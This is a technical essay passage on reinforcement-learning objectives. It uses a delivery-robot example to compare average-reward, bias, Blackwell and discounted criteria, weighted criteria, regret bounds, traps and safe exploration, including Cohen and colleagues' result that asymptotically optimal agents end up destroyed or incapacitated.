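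The last case is a risk-averse agent. In Pitera and Stettner (2026), *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, the agent scores a random total X by (1/θ) ln E[exp(θX)], where a negative θ makes it cautious. With θ = −0.1, an even chance of 0 or 20 scores only about 5.7, well below its average of 10. If discounting shrinks the stakes to 0 or 2, the score is about 0.95, close to the average of 1. A discounting agent therefore becomes less cautious about later steps, and its best action depends on how many steps have passed as well as on the state.

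Blackwell's proof then fails because there are infinitely many such time-dependent policies. *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control* (2024) gives a second reason, that the values are no longer ratios of polynomials in γ. Pitera and Stettner prove a weaker result. For each step n, if γ is above some threshold, applying the discounting agent's step-n rule at every step maximizes the long-run risk-sensitive average.

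The threshold sometimes has to depend on n. For any fixed γ, the agent becomes less cautious over time until it acts as if it were indifferent to risk. If that behaviour is not optimal for the long-run risk-sensitive average, no single γ works for every step. The version of the theorem that Pitera and Stettner present also assumes that every action can lead from any state to any other in one step, which rules out traps and states that the agent leaves for good. They say weaker conditions are enough, but these still require the states to communicate.

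## Why a better average still outweighs any finite loss

Bias optimality and Blackwell optimality rank the careful robot above the reckless one only because both robots have the same gain. If the gains differ, however slightly, no finite loss can change the ranking. For example, suppose the robot has a fourth action in Start, "invest", which might mean rebuilding the whole site so that every later job goes a little faster. Investing gives a reward of −1,000,000 and leads to a new state, Upgrade.

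| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | invest | −1,000,000 | Upgrade |
| Upgrade | continue | 1.001 | Upgrade |

Investing has a gain of 1.001, the highest available. After T steps, the investor has earned −1,000,000 + 1.001(T − 1) and the careful robot has earned T − 1, so the investor needs a billion steps in Upgrade to catch up. That takes about 32 years at one step per second, or about 114,000 years at one step per hour, the pace of Reinhardt and colleagues' industrial process. In the 20 years of that process, the investor would make up about 175 of the 1,000,000 by which it trails the careful robot.

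The bias of investing is −1,000,001.001 at Start, about a million below careful's. But no other policy matches its gain of 1.001, so there is no tie for the bias to break, and investing is the only bias-optimal and the only Blackwell-optimal choice. A discounter prefers it once 0.001γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 1,000,000, or equivalently once γ/(1 − γ) exceeds a billion. A loss of 10³⁰ would push the threshold for γ closer to 1 without changing the optimal choice.

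### Five axioms

Perhaps a cleverer refinement of the average would reject "invest". Economists who rank endless streams of utility have worked out what such a ranking would have to give up. They start from five conditions, or axioms, which here apply to streams of expected rewards:

- More is better: a stream that gives at least as much at every step, and more at some step, ranks higher.
- Equal treatment: swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference.
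- Consistency: suppose we cut two streams off after n steps and fill the rest with zeros. If the first stream ranks higher for every n from some point on, then the uncut first stream ranks at least as high as the second.
- Stationarity: putting the same reward in front of both streams doesn't change their ranking. The economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed this one in 1960.
- Independent zero points: adding the same stream to both sides doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't matter where we set the zero of the reward scale at each step.

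Any ranking that satisfies all five puts the stream with the higher average first. The proof is short.

1. By equal treatment, a reward of 5 at step 3 is worth the same as a reward of 5 at step 1. By independent zero points, this is still true when we add the rest of a stream to both sides. We can therefore move all the rewards in a finite stream to step 1 without changing its rank, and then more is better says that the higher total wins.
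2. If one endless stream has a higher average than another, its running total is ahead after every n from some point on. Every long enough cut-off version therefore ranks higher, and by consistency the endless stream ranks at least as high.
3. To show that it ranks strictly higher, take 1 off its first reward. The average stays the same, so the reduced stream still ranks at least as high as the other one, and the original is better than the reduced stream.

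The average criterion breaks the first axiom because it ignores the reckless robot's loss of 1000. Comparing gains first and then biases satisfies all five axioms, so it must rank "invest" first. Blackwell optimality breaks equal treatment because it prefers a late loss to an early one, but only when gain and bias are both tied.

Building the ranking from discounted totals does not help either. In *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) rank streams by how the difference between their discounted totals behaves as the discount factor tends to 1. Their criterion meets the usual conditions of efficiency, equity and comparability between people, and it can compare more pairs of streams than the overtaking criterion can. For stationary policies in a finite MDP, it ranks by gain first and uses bias only to break ties.

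### Which axiom could we give up?

The result still holds without stationarity, because the proof doesn't use it. For example, a ranking that compares totals only after even numbers of steps violates stationarity but still puts "invest" first.

Dropping consistency doesn't help here either. Over the first two billion steps, the investor's total is higher. On every step after that, the investor earns 0.001 more. We can move the rewards of the first two billion steps to step 1, as in the proof, and then the investor is ahead at step 1, level on the steps we emptied and ahead on all the others. More is better does the rest. (Consistency matters when the stream with the higher average keeps having bad steps.)

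Anyone who rejects "invest" has to give up "more is better", "equal treatment" or "independent zero points". Giving up only "more is better" is unattractive, and it isn't enough, because the plain average violates that principle and still favors "invest".

If we give up independent zero points, we can use a ranking that gives priority to the worst step. In *What Is Sustainable Development?*, Chichilnisky (1997) discusses a rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, that ranks streams by their lowest value alone. She objects that it ignores improvements everywhere else. We can meet that objection by comparing the lowest rewards, then the second lowest, and so on, over the first n steps for all large n. This version satisfies the other four axioms and rejects "invest" because of the −1,000,000. But it would also reject a single loss of 1 in return for a million per step forever. It also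 prefers the gamble to the careful robot's choice, because the gamble's expected reward never falls below 0.99, while the careful robot starts with a 0.

A milder version would count large losses more than proportionally. If the loss of 1,000,000 counted a thousand times over, the investor would break even after a trillion steps instead of a billion, and "invest" would still rank first.

That leaves equal treatment. Ordinary discounting gives it up and keeps the other four axioms.

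### What is a permanent improvement worth?

To a discounter, an extra reward of 1 per step forever, starting on the next step, is worth γ/(1 − γ) now. "Invest" gives up 1,000,000 to gain 0.001 per step forever, so a discounter prefers it to "careful" only if γ/(1 − γ) is more than a billion. The gamble gains 10 but gives up 0.01 per step forever, so a discounter prefers it to "careful" only if γ/(1 − γ) is less than a thousand. A discounter therefore chooses "careful" when γ/(1 − γ) is between a thousand and a billion.

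At γ = 0.99, the largest immediate loss worth accepting for one extra unit of reward per step, starting at the next step, is 99. The robot rejects "invest", whose discounted total is about −999,901 against 99 for "careful", but it takes the gamble. At γ = 0.9999 the limit is 9,999, and the robot rejects both. Under the gain criterion there is in effect no finite limit, so an agent that maximizes the gain will accept any finite loss for any permanent improvement and will never give up a permanent improvement for a finite reward.

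A wide range of discount factors gives the answer most people would want in this example, but the range disappears if the gamble's reward is 20 million instead of 10 million for the same 1% risk of ending in Trap. That is two billion per permanent unit, so any discounter patient enough to refuse the gamble would also be patient enough to invest. Someone might reasonably refuse both the gamble and the investment because they see a risk of ruin as different in kind from a slightly faster job. No discount factor represents that view, because each one weighs permanent units against one-time rewards at the same rate in both choices.

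### Adding the average to a discounted total

In *A Weighted Markov Decision Process*, Krass, Filar and Sinha (1992) combine the two criteria instead of choosing between them. Liu and Filar (2001) argue in *Weighted Markov decision processes with perturbation* that there is a case for combining the criteria in any application for which both have been proposed. Feinberg and Shwartz report in *Mixed Criteria* that an early use, in 1982, was managing the pavements of a statewide road system.

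With a weight λ between 0 and 1 on the discounted part, the score is

W = λ(1 − γ)v + (1 − λ)g,

where v is the discounted total and g is the gain. The factor 1 − γ turns v into a reward per step, so that the two parts are on the same scale. With γ = 0.99, the parts are as follows.

| Action | (1 − γ)v | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 0.99 | 1 |
| Reckless | −9.01 | 1 |
| Gamble | 1.0801 | 0.99 |
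| Invest | −9,999.009 | 1.001 |

The robot gambles if λ, the weight on the discounted part, is above about 0.0999, invests if λ is below about one ten-millionth, and is careful in between. A λ of 1% is more than enough to stop it investing, and leaves enough weight on the gain to stop it gambling.

In this example, a single, higher discount factor leads to the same choices as the weighted score. Under the weighted score, the largest immediate loss worth accepting for one extra unit of reward per step forever after is 100/λ − 1. With λ = 0.01 that is 9,999, the same as discounting at 0.9999. But the two methods treat later losses differently. Discounting at 0.9999 makes a loss of 1,000 that comes 2,000 steps from now equivalent to a loss of about 819 today. Under the weighted score it is equivalent to a loss of only about 0.000002, because the discounted part has faded by then and the gain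 ignores any single loss. The weighted score therefore counts near-term rewards and the long-run average, but it still gives almost no weight to a finite loss that comes late enough.

### Two dictatorships

In economics, *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (Chichilnisky, 1996) derives the same kind of sum from two axioms about fairness between generations. One axiom rules out a "dictatorship of the present". A criterion is such a dictatorship if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is some date after which nothing that happens could reverse the ranking. Every discounted sum of bounded rewards is a dictatorship in this sense. With γ = 0.99, for instance, the robot takes the gamble, and would still take it if gambling meant earning nothing after step 239.

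The other axiom rules out a "dictatorship of the future", in which changes to any finite number of generations never affect the ranking. The long-run average violates this axiom. Bias optimality technically doesn't meet the definition of such a dictatorship, since the first step can break a tie, but even a small difference in the average still outweighs changes to any finite number of generations.

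Chichilnisky also requires the criterion to rank every pair of streams and to respond to an improvement for any one generation. She proves that such criteria exist, and that any of them that is also continuous and values each generation's utility independently is a weighted sum over the generations, with positive weights whose total is finite, plus a term that depends only on the distant future. The second term is 0 for any stream with finitely many nonzero entries, so this form has the same problem with the loss at step 2,001 as the robot's weighted score.

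Her axioms don't determine how large the second term should be. With γ = 0.99, any λ from 0.9 down to 0.00000001 satisfies both "no dictatorship" axioms, but the robot gambles at one end of that range and invests at the other.

### Always better to invest tomorrow

So far the robot has faced its choice only once. Suppose it can instead invest from Work at any step, for the same loss of 1,000,000. Let γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.01. Investing at once lowers the discounted part of the score by about 100 and raises the gain part by only 0.00099, so the total score falls. Waiting N steps before investing multiplies the loss of 100 by 0.99^N and leaves the increase of 0.00099 unchanged. After 2,000 steps the loss is only about 0.0000002, so investing raises the score. Waiting one more step always raises it further, but a robot that waits forever never gets the 0.00099, so no policy is optimal.

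The plain average made the agent indifferent between moving today and moving tomorrow. Here the score actively favours tomorrow.

The best deterministic stationary policy in this problem is never to invest. A robot that invests with probability one in a hundred million at each step does better, with a net improvement of about 0.00089, and a smaller probability does better still. Krass, Filar and Sinha found that, in general, randomized stationary policies can outperform deterministic ones, policies that change over time can outperform both, and an optimal policy may not exist. Feinberg and Shwartz report from the same work that, for any chosen margin, a finite MDP always has a policy that comes within that margin of the best possible score and becomes stationary after some step. Other results in their survey suggest that such a policy maximizes the discounted part until a fixed date, then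 switches to maximizing the average.

Feinberg and Shwartz prefer to replace the average with a second discounted total whose discount factor is close to 1. Finite MDPs then have optimal policies that we can compute. If the second factor is 1 − 10⁻¹², the robot should wait about 3,400 steps and then invest, because by then waiting another step would lose more than it gains. But the optimal policy may have to depend on the time step. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that with several discount factors, there may be no stationary policy, randomized or not, that is close to optimal.

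A policy that depends on the date can keep the robot from ever investing if the robot keeps replanning. If it redid the calculation after 3,400 steps, with that step as the new beginning, it would decide to wait another 3,400, and it would do the same each time it replanned. This happens because the policy breaks stationarity, which a single discount factor satisfies.

Chichilnisky has a related result for an economy that lives off a renewable resource. When the objective has a discounted term and a long-run term, an optimal path exists if and only if the discount rate falls to zero over time. The robot example shows why. If we replace the weight 0.99^t on step t with 1/t², the weights fall quickly at first and then ever more slowly. All the steps after t together weigh about t times as much as step t, so the largest one-time loss worth accepting for a permanent improvement grows with time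 and eventually passes a billion. An optimal policy exists again, and it is to invest at about step two billion.

She cites experiments in which people seem to discount roughly this way, at about 15% a year over periods up to five years, 5% over thirty to fifty years and 2% over a century, though she calls the evidence tentative.

### Is infinite patience reasonable?

The case for the long-run average is that no moment matters less just because it comes later. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and economist, wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible". At a discount rate of 2% a year, a life that begins 35 years from now counts for half as much as an identical life that begins today. Li and Wakker give axioms for ranking streams by their average. They interpret the average as patience when the entries in a stream are moments in time, and as fairness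 when the entries are people.

Chichilnisky's illustration is that, at a discount rate of 5% a year, the world's entire output 200 years from now is worth only a few hundred thousand dollars today, about the price of an apartment. The arithmetic looks wrong. Discounting at that rate for 200 years divides a sum by about 17,000, so $30 trillion, roughly the world's annual output when she wrote, would be worth about $1.7 billion, which is still absurdly little to spend on saving the world.

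The best-known objection is that infinite patience requires too much sacrifice from whoever comes first. In 1999 the economist Kenneth Arrow restated an argument by Koopmans about a generation that can invest its income. Each unit it gives up yields a small return in every later period, forever. If later periods count as much as earlier ones, giving up more is always better, up to nearly all of the generation's income, however small the return. "Invest" has the same structure.

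But in both cases the trouble comes more from assuming that the steps go on forever than from treating them equally. When discounting stands for a chance of ending at each step, γ/(1 − γ) is the expected number of further steps. We can count every step that happens in full, as Ramsey wanted, and still reject "invest" unless we expect more than a billion further steps. For a robot that runs for exactly 175,200 steps, the undiscounted totals are 175,199 for "careful", 174,199 for "reckless", about 173,457 for the gamble and about −824,626 for "invest". A plain sum over a realistic lifetime puts all four in a sensible order without a discount factor or weights.

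Chichilnisky accepts that life on earth will end, but defends the infinite horizon as a guide to long finite ones. In her resource model, as T grows, the best plan that treats T generations equally spends more of its time near the sustainable optimum. This is a good defence if T is large enough. For the robot, T must be a billion steps, which the designer cannot learn from the limit alone.

Infinite patience also requires great confidence in the model. Suppose each step in Upgrade has a one-in-a-million chance of undoing the improvement and returning the robot to Work. A robot that invests then spends a million steps in Upgrade on average and recovers 1,000 of the 1,000,000 it lost. Both policies now have a gain of 1, so they must be compared by bias, which is higher for "careful". "Invest" is bias-optimal only if the chance of losing the improvement is at most one in a billion per step.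 To rule out a larger chance with 95% confidence, an engineer would have to watch Upgrade for about three billion steps without a failure, three times as long as the robot needs to recover the loss.

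## What learning guarantees count and what they miss

So far the robot's designer has known every reward and every transition probability. A learning agent has to discover them by acting, and it can lose reward or fall into a trap while it does so. Researchers measure its losses by its regret, the difference between what it would have earned at the optimal gain g\* on every step and what it actually earned:

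R(T) = T × g\* − (r(0) + r(1) + … + r(T − 1)).

Regret includes the finite losses that the average ignores. In the original problem, with only Start and Work, the careful robot's regret is 1 after any number of steps and the reckless robot's is 1001. These values are the policies' biases at Start with the sign reversed. But a permanent loss makes regret grow in proportion to T. The gambler's expected regret is 0.01T − 9.01, which exceeds the reckless robot's after about 101,000 steps.

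### A million inside a square root

Theorems about learning usually give a growth rate for the regret, such as O(√T), rather than the regret itself. A rate of O(√T) means that the regret is at most C√T for some constant C. The learner's average reward then approaches the optimal gain, because √T/T tends to 0.

Suppose one learner has a regret of √T after T steps, and another is identical except that it once causes a loss of 1,000,000. The second learner's regret is at most √T + 1,000,000, which is no more than 1,000,001 × √T for every T ≥ 1, so both learners have O(√T) regret. Yet that one loss equals all the regret the second learner otherwise accumulates in its first trillion steps, or about 31,700 years at one step per second. Even a learner that caused the same loss at every step whose number is a perfect square would have O(√T) regret, because at most √T of the first T steps are perfect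 squares.

More explicit bounds show what the constant depends on. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, cites one that Auer and colleagues proved in 2009. Up to logarithmic factors and a fixed multiple, the regret is at most

d × S × √(A × T),

where d is the diameter (the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect), S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. With d = 10, S = 10 and A = 4, this is 200√T.

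The bound assumes rewards between 0 and 1. To apply it to a problem with rewards from −1,000,000 to 1, we have to rescale the rewards to that range and then multiply the bound by 1,000,001. After a million steps, the bound allows 200,000 losses of 1,000,000 each. A learner may do far better than this in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Sublinear regret (regret that grows more slowly than T) also requires a learner to make permanent improvements in average reward, however large the finite loss. If the robot can invest from Work at any step, the optimal gain is 1.001, and a robot that never invests adds 0.001 to its regret on every step. A learner with sublinear regret must therefore invest eventually and accept the loss of 1,000,000.

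### Why every mistake has to be reversible

The diameter d appears in the bound because it limits how much reward the learner can lose through one mistake. If the learner ends up in a bad part of the MDP, it can get back in at most d steps on average, so it loses at most about d steps' worth of reward. If it can't get back from some state, d is infinite and the bound no longer limits the loss.

No algorithm can remove this restriction entirely. Suppose Start has two doors, one leading to Work and the other to Trap, and the learner cannot tell which is which. It picks the left door with some probability p. If Trap is behind the left door, the learner's expected regret is pT, and if Trap is behind the right door, it is (1 − p)T. One of these is at least T/2, so no learner has sublinear regret in both cases.

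Theorists therefore usually make assumptions that rule out this problem. Boone and Tuynman consider only communicating MDPs, on the grounds that a learner has to explore everywhere and shouldn't be punished for getting stuck. Leike makes a similar assumption for environments that aren't MDPs. He calls an environment recoverable if the agent can recover from its mistakes there, and proves that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in such environments. At intervals, this algorithm picks a possible environment at random, weighted by its probability given the evidence, and acts as if that environment were the real one.

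Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, object that such an assumption leaves no real danger in the problem. An algorithm designed for the wrong kind of noise often performs only slightly worse than expected, they argue, but one designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them. (They call MDPs without traps "ergodic", meaning what earlier sections call communicating.)

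Reversibility in this sense concerns only where the agent can go. If the reckless robot can walk back to Start, its mistake is reversible, but the 1000 is still lost.

The bound also helps little when mistakes can be reversed only slowly. Suppose someone repairs trapped robots, but a repair takes a million steps. The diameter is then at least a million. With three states and three actions, the bound is more than 5 million × √T, even if we ignore the constant factor and the logarithms. A learner with rewards between 0 and 1 can't lose more than T in T steps, so the bound is uninformative until T passes about 27 trillion.

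### An agent that must try everything

Cohen and colleagues study an agent that must learn to cope with any environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, including environments with traps. At each step, the agent picks an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. What happens next may depend on the whole history, and the environment never resets.

Their criterion is discounted future reward, not the long-run average. The value of a policy π at step t is

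V = (1/Γ) × E[γ(t) r(t) + γ(t + 1) r(t + 1) + …],

where γ(t) is the weight on step t and Γ is the sum of the weights from step t onwards. With ordinary discounting, V is 1 − γ times the discounted total, starting from the present. The division by Γ is necessary because the weights shrink over time. Without it, every policy's value would tend to 0 and all policies would look alike in the limit.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best value available from its current position tends to 0 with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time tends to 0. Thompson sampling meets the weak version. Inq, an agent that explores more when it expects to learn more, meets the strong version under ordinary discounting.

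The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, that the agent's value does not get arbitrarily close to 1. This rules out near-maximal reward forever but allows occasional maximal rewards. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven" and add that, even without it, the result holds for all the asymptotically optimal agents known when they wrote.

Under it, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. An event is inaccessible if the agent stops getting recognizable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call "incapacitated". The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, whose opportunities may continue as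 long as they don't recur at a positive long-run rate.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything again and again:

1. Suppose the agent keeps having the chance to take the stairs but takes them only five times in its life.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the sixth time the agent takes the stairs. From then on, it gives the maximum reward forever.
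3. The agent never takes the stairs a sixth time, so it sees the same things in both environments and acts the same way in both.
4. In the second environment, taking the stairs once more has a value of 1. The agent's own value stays below 1 by a margin, because of the No Heaven assumption. The gap therefore doesn't tend to 0.
5. The second environment is computable, so this contradicts asymptotic optimality.

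The same argument works for any number in place of five, so the agent takes the stairs infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument by induction to plans of several steps, since an agent that often completes all but the last step is repeatedly one step away from the imagined heaven.

If each attempt at some plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε, it survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to 0. The attempts never stop, though they may become rarer, so the agent is eventually destroyed with probability 1, like the delivery robot on the direct route.

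### How serious is the result?

The word "incapacitated" is one weak point. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a chess program can't destroy itself and that nobody would call it incapacitated for that reason. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world is different, because almost any useful ability could also be used for self-destruction. A hospital, for example, may have to take away a patient's pens to stop him from harming himself. Their argument is plausible for a robot that can roam a city, but less so for one whose designers removed hazards such as unsafe stairs before switching it on.

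The other weak point is the requirement that an agent succeed in every computable environment. The imagined environment in the proof is absurd, and a sensible agent would give it very little weight. One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He never tried it, although he worried that he might be missing something enormous. By leaving the idea untested he failed to be asymptotically optimal, but he also avoided a jump that could have killed him.

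An agent that maximizes its expected reward given its beliefs can behave like the child. In an example from the same paper, action 0 always gives 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step onwards, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially believes with probability 1/2 that it gives 0 forever. With γ = 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0, it then believes with probability 102/103 that action 1 will never work. Another attempt has an expected value of at most about 0.46, which is less than the 0.5 from action 0, so the agent should stop exploring.

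This reluctance to explore can save an agent from a trap, but it can also keep the agent from a permanent improvement. If action 1 starts to work at step 200, the agent will earn 1/2 per step forever when it could have earned 1, and its regret will grow in proportion to T.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions, and otherwise acts on its own beliefs. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking for help tends to 0. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Cohen and colleagues also describe Kosoy's earlier agent for finite MDPs, which takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there.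 If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, this agent's total regret stays finite.

Both results depend on the mentor's safety. A mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without recognizing the danger. Cohen and colleagues therefore doubt that a mentor who just vetoes bad actions would be enough in a complex environment.

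### What a trapped agent is compared with

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best it could do from where it is now. Once the agent is in a trap, all its remaining options are equally bad, so, as Cohen and colleagues note, it is acting optimally whichever one it takes.

The running example shows how little this requires. After one step, every robot is in Work, Trap or Upgrade, where it has only one action. So from then on, the careful, reckless, gambling and investing robots all have a gap of 0 between their value and the best available value, whichever action they took in Start.

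A finite loss vanishes from the long-run average because it is divided by an ever longer time. Asymptotic optimality excludes the loss as soon as it is past, because the value at step t includes nothing from before step t. It also misses the lasting loss from entering Trap, which the average counts. The gamble's gain is 0.99, against 1 for the careful action, because the average still compares Trap with what was possible at the beginning.

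Sublinear regret is the more demanding guarantee because it compares the agent's rewards with what the best policy would have earned from the beginning. Cohen and colleagues show that even an agent that only has to do well from wherever it ends up can be doomed by the exploration this requires. They consider this result more substantial than the familiar fact that learners with sublinear regret guarantees for trap-free MDPs fall into traps where traps exist.

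### Ties that no amount of data can confirm

Bias and Blackwell optimality count finite losses, but a policy that meets either criterion can be hard to learn. Both use the bias only to break ties in gain, and noisy data may never be enough to determine whether there is a tie.

Boone and Tuynman show this with a problem in which only one number is unknown. The agent can stay in either of two states, s₁ and s₂, or move to the other. Transitions are deterministic, but the observed rewards are noisy, with variance 1.

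| Action | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Stay in s₁ | 2 |
| Move from s₂ to s₁ | 3 |
| Stay in s₂ | 2 + θ |
| Move from s₁ to s₂ | 0 |

The policies "settle in s₁" and "settle in s₂" have gains of 2 and 2 + θ. Settling in s₁ is better if θ is negative, and settling in s₂ is better if θ is positive. If θ is 0, the gains are equal, and settling in s₁ is better because it has the higher bias, by 2 for an agent that starts in s₁ and by 1 for one that starts in s₂.

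Every θ has exactly one bias-optimal policy, but a learner can never be sure that θ is 0. After n observations, its estimate of θ is typically off by about 1/√n. A million observations narrow the error to about 0.001, which is still too large to distinguish a θ of 0.0001 from 0. When θ is 0, the estimate is positive half the time, so a learner that simply solves its estimated MDP will recommend the wrong policy half the time, no matter how much data it has.

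In this example, the wrong choice reduces total reward by 1 or 2. If the move from s₁ to s₂ gave a reward of −1,000,000 instead of 0, the learner would face much the same choice as the robot that can invest. Whether it should accept that loss would depend on whether θ is slightly positive or exactly 0.

### A tolerance that shrinks slowly

The remedy is to treat policies as tied until the data clearly separate them. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, HOPE (Higher Order Policy iteration Epsilonized), repeats the following steps:

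1. Estimate the MDP from all the data so far.
2. Find the actions that are within a tolerance ε of the best for the gain. Among those, find the best for the bias, again within ε, and so on up to the desired level of Veinott's ladder.
3. Recommend a policy that uses the remaining actions.
4. Take a random action, with equal probability for each, and record the result.

The tolerance after t steps is t^(−1/4). Sampling errors shrink faster, roughly as t^(−1/2). After 10,000 steps, the tolerance is 0.1 and the typical error is about 0.01. After 100 million steps, they are 0.01 and about 0.0001. A true tie therefore stays within the tolerance, while any real difference eventually exceeds it because the tolerance shrinks to 0. Boone and Tuynman prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to 0, whether the goal is gain, bias or Blackwell optimality.

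The tolerance delays the discovery of small differences. A θ of 0.001 exceeds t^(−1/4) only after about a trillion steps, although about a million observations are enough to reduce the sampling error to that size. Until then, HOPE tends to recommend the policy with the better bias. If the move to s₂ lost 1,000,000, this mistake would be sensible for a long time, because a gain of 0.001 per step takes a billion steps to make up the loss.

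The guarantee covers only what HOPE recommends, not what it does while it learns. HOPE keeps choosing actions at random, including any that lose 1,000,000, for as long as it runs. It could recommend the careful policy while choosing the reckless action half the time it is in Start.

### When can the learner stop?

A guarantee that a learner's recommendation will probably be correct eventually does not establish that it is already correct. Boone and Tuynman therefore ask when a learner can stop with a certificate, a guarantee that its recommendation is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ chosen in advance.

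Boone and Tuynman prove that a learner can stop with a certificate in a communicating MDP if and only if that MDP has exactly one Bellman-optimal policy. A policy is Bellman optimal if its own gain and bias satisfy the two nested optimality equations, so no single change of action looks better. The uniqueness condition is the same for gain, bias and Blackwell optimality, so aiming for a less demanding criterion doesn't help.

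The proof uses the fact that a learner that stops has made only finitely many observations. In any sufficiently similar MDP, it would probably have seen much the same and made the same recommendation. Boone and Tuynman show that when an MDP has two Bellman-optimal policies, a tiny change to the MDP can make either one the only gain-optimal policy. They lower the rewards of all the actions that the chosen policy doesn't use, then adjust the transitions slightly so that every state stays reachable. This works for unichain policies, and they prove that if there are at least two Bellman-optimal policies, at least two of them are unichain. No single recommendation is right in all the nearby MDPs, so the learner can't safely stop.

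At θ = 0 in the example, both "settle in s₁" and "settle in s₂" are Bellman optimal. A learner therefore can't even certify that a policy is gain optimal, although both are.

Some ties in gain don't cause this problem. Suppose the robot in the original problem can also return from Work to Start for a reward of 0, which makes the MDP communicating. The careful and reckless policies still have equal gain if the robot stays in Work once it gets there. But in the second equation, the reckless action falls short by 1000 and returning falls short by 2. The careful policy is therefore the only Bellman-optimal one, so a learner can stop with a certificate.

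The robot may need a long time to certify that it shouldn't be reckless. Boone and Tuynman's stopping rule compares the uncertainty in the estimates with the smallest shortfall of any other action. After we rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall of 2 becomes about 0.002. For δ = 5%, the rule then requires more than a billion trials of every action. Each reckless trial loses 1000, so the robot would lose over a trillion before it could stop. A better rule might need far fewer trials, but Boone and Tuynman leave open how few are possible.

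### Algorithms that look after the journey

Some algorithms are designed to improve what happens before the agent settles. An early one is Dewanto and Gallagher's 2021 policy gradient method, which adjusts a policy in small steps that raise its estimated score. It raises the gain first and then the bias, with a penalty for losing gain. It must use noisy estimates to detect when the gain has stopped improving. If it switches to the bias too early, the penalty preserves a gain that wasn't the best available.

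Yu and Heidt propose three algorithms for multichain MDPs. The first, called the base algorithm, follows their three steps, described earlier, for finding the optimal gain. It learns from data how good each region is and where to settle. They prove that, with probability 1, all its policies are gain optimal after some finite time.

Because those steps count every reward on the way as 0, the base algorithm can miss obvious improvements. In one example, the agent can stay in state x for a reward of 0 per step, or leave for state z, which also gives 0 per step. Leaving gives a single reward, which is 1 in one version of the example and −1 in the other. The base algorithm treats both versions the same, so it may miss the reward in the first and take an avoidable loss in the second.

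The second algorithm fills this gap by approximately solving both nested equations. It keeps every action whose expected gain is within a tolerance of the best. Like HOPE, it errs on the side of keeping too many actions, because dropping even one that is truly tied could eliminate every optimal policy. It also uses a looser threshold for keeping an action than for admitting one, so that a borderline action doesn't enter and leave the set forever.

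The third algorithm is the approximate method for bias optimality mentioned earlier. To estimate the bias, it subtracts the estimated gain from each reward and learns the discounted total of what is left, using a discount factor γ close to 1.

Yu and Heidt tested the algorithms on 100 randomly generated multichain MDPs, with discounted Q-learning as a baseline. They counted a starting state as gain optimal if the learned policy's gain from it was within 0.01 of the best. They also measured the mean total reward each final policy collected before settling in a recurrent class. For comparison, they computed a bias-optimal policy directly from the true MDP.

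| Algorithm | Gain-optimal states | Reward before settling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | About 96%, the highest of the three | Much worse than the other two |
| Second (both equations) | Slightly lower | The best of the three |
| Third (near bias-optimal) | Between the other two | Close to the second and to the bias-optimal policy |

The base algorithm had the worst transient rewards, largely because of the routes it took out of regions it had decided to leave. Taking transient rewards into account greatly improved them while slightly reducing the gain, and Yu and Heidt consider the third algorithm a good compromise.

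Yu and Heidt call these results preliminary. The measure of transient reward doesn't subtract the gain, so a policy that lingers in transient states with positive rewards can score well by taking longer to settle. Comparing biases directly would avoid this, but they leave that for later work. The margin of 0.01 would also be lenient in the robot example, since a gamble with a 0.9% risk of ending in Trap would count as gain optimal. They report that smaller margins gave similar results in their tests.

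The experiments also leave out losses during learning. In each round, the algorithms updated every state and action in turn, so they never had to reach a state by acting, and a trap couldn't cut off their data about other states. The theory behind them likewise allows data from a simulator or several agents, but a single robot that has fallen into Trap can't collect any more data about Work.

All three algorithms also need to know which states each action could lead to (the transition graph), though not the probabilities. An engineer who leaves a rare leak out of the graph therefore causes the same large error in the gain as one who sets its probability to zero. Yu and Heidt suggest that an agent could in principle learn the graph by exploring, but some robot would have to fall down the stairs to discover that they can lead to Trap.

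## Choosing objectives for agents that can do harm

The designer of an agent that can do harm needs to know whether the harm happens once, recurs or lasts forever, and whether the agent can recover from it. The reckless action causes a single loss, the gamble risks a permanent one, and investing accepts a large single loss for a permanent improvement. The table shows which action each criterion prefers, with the careful action's score first in the brackets.

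| Criterion | Careful or reckless | Careful or gamble | Careful or invest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain | Tie (1, 1) | Careful (1, 0.99) | Invest (1, 1.001) |
| Bias | Careful (−1, −1001) | Careful (higher gain) | Invest (higher gain) |
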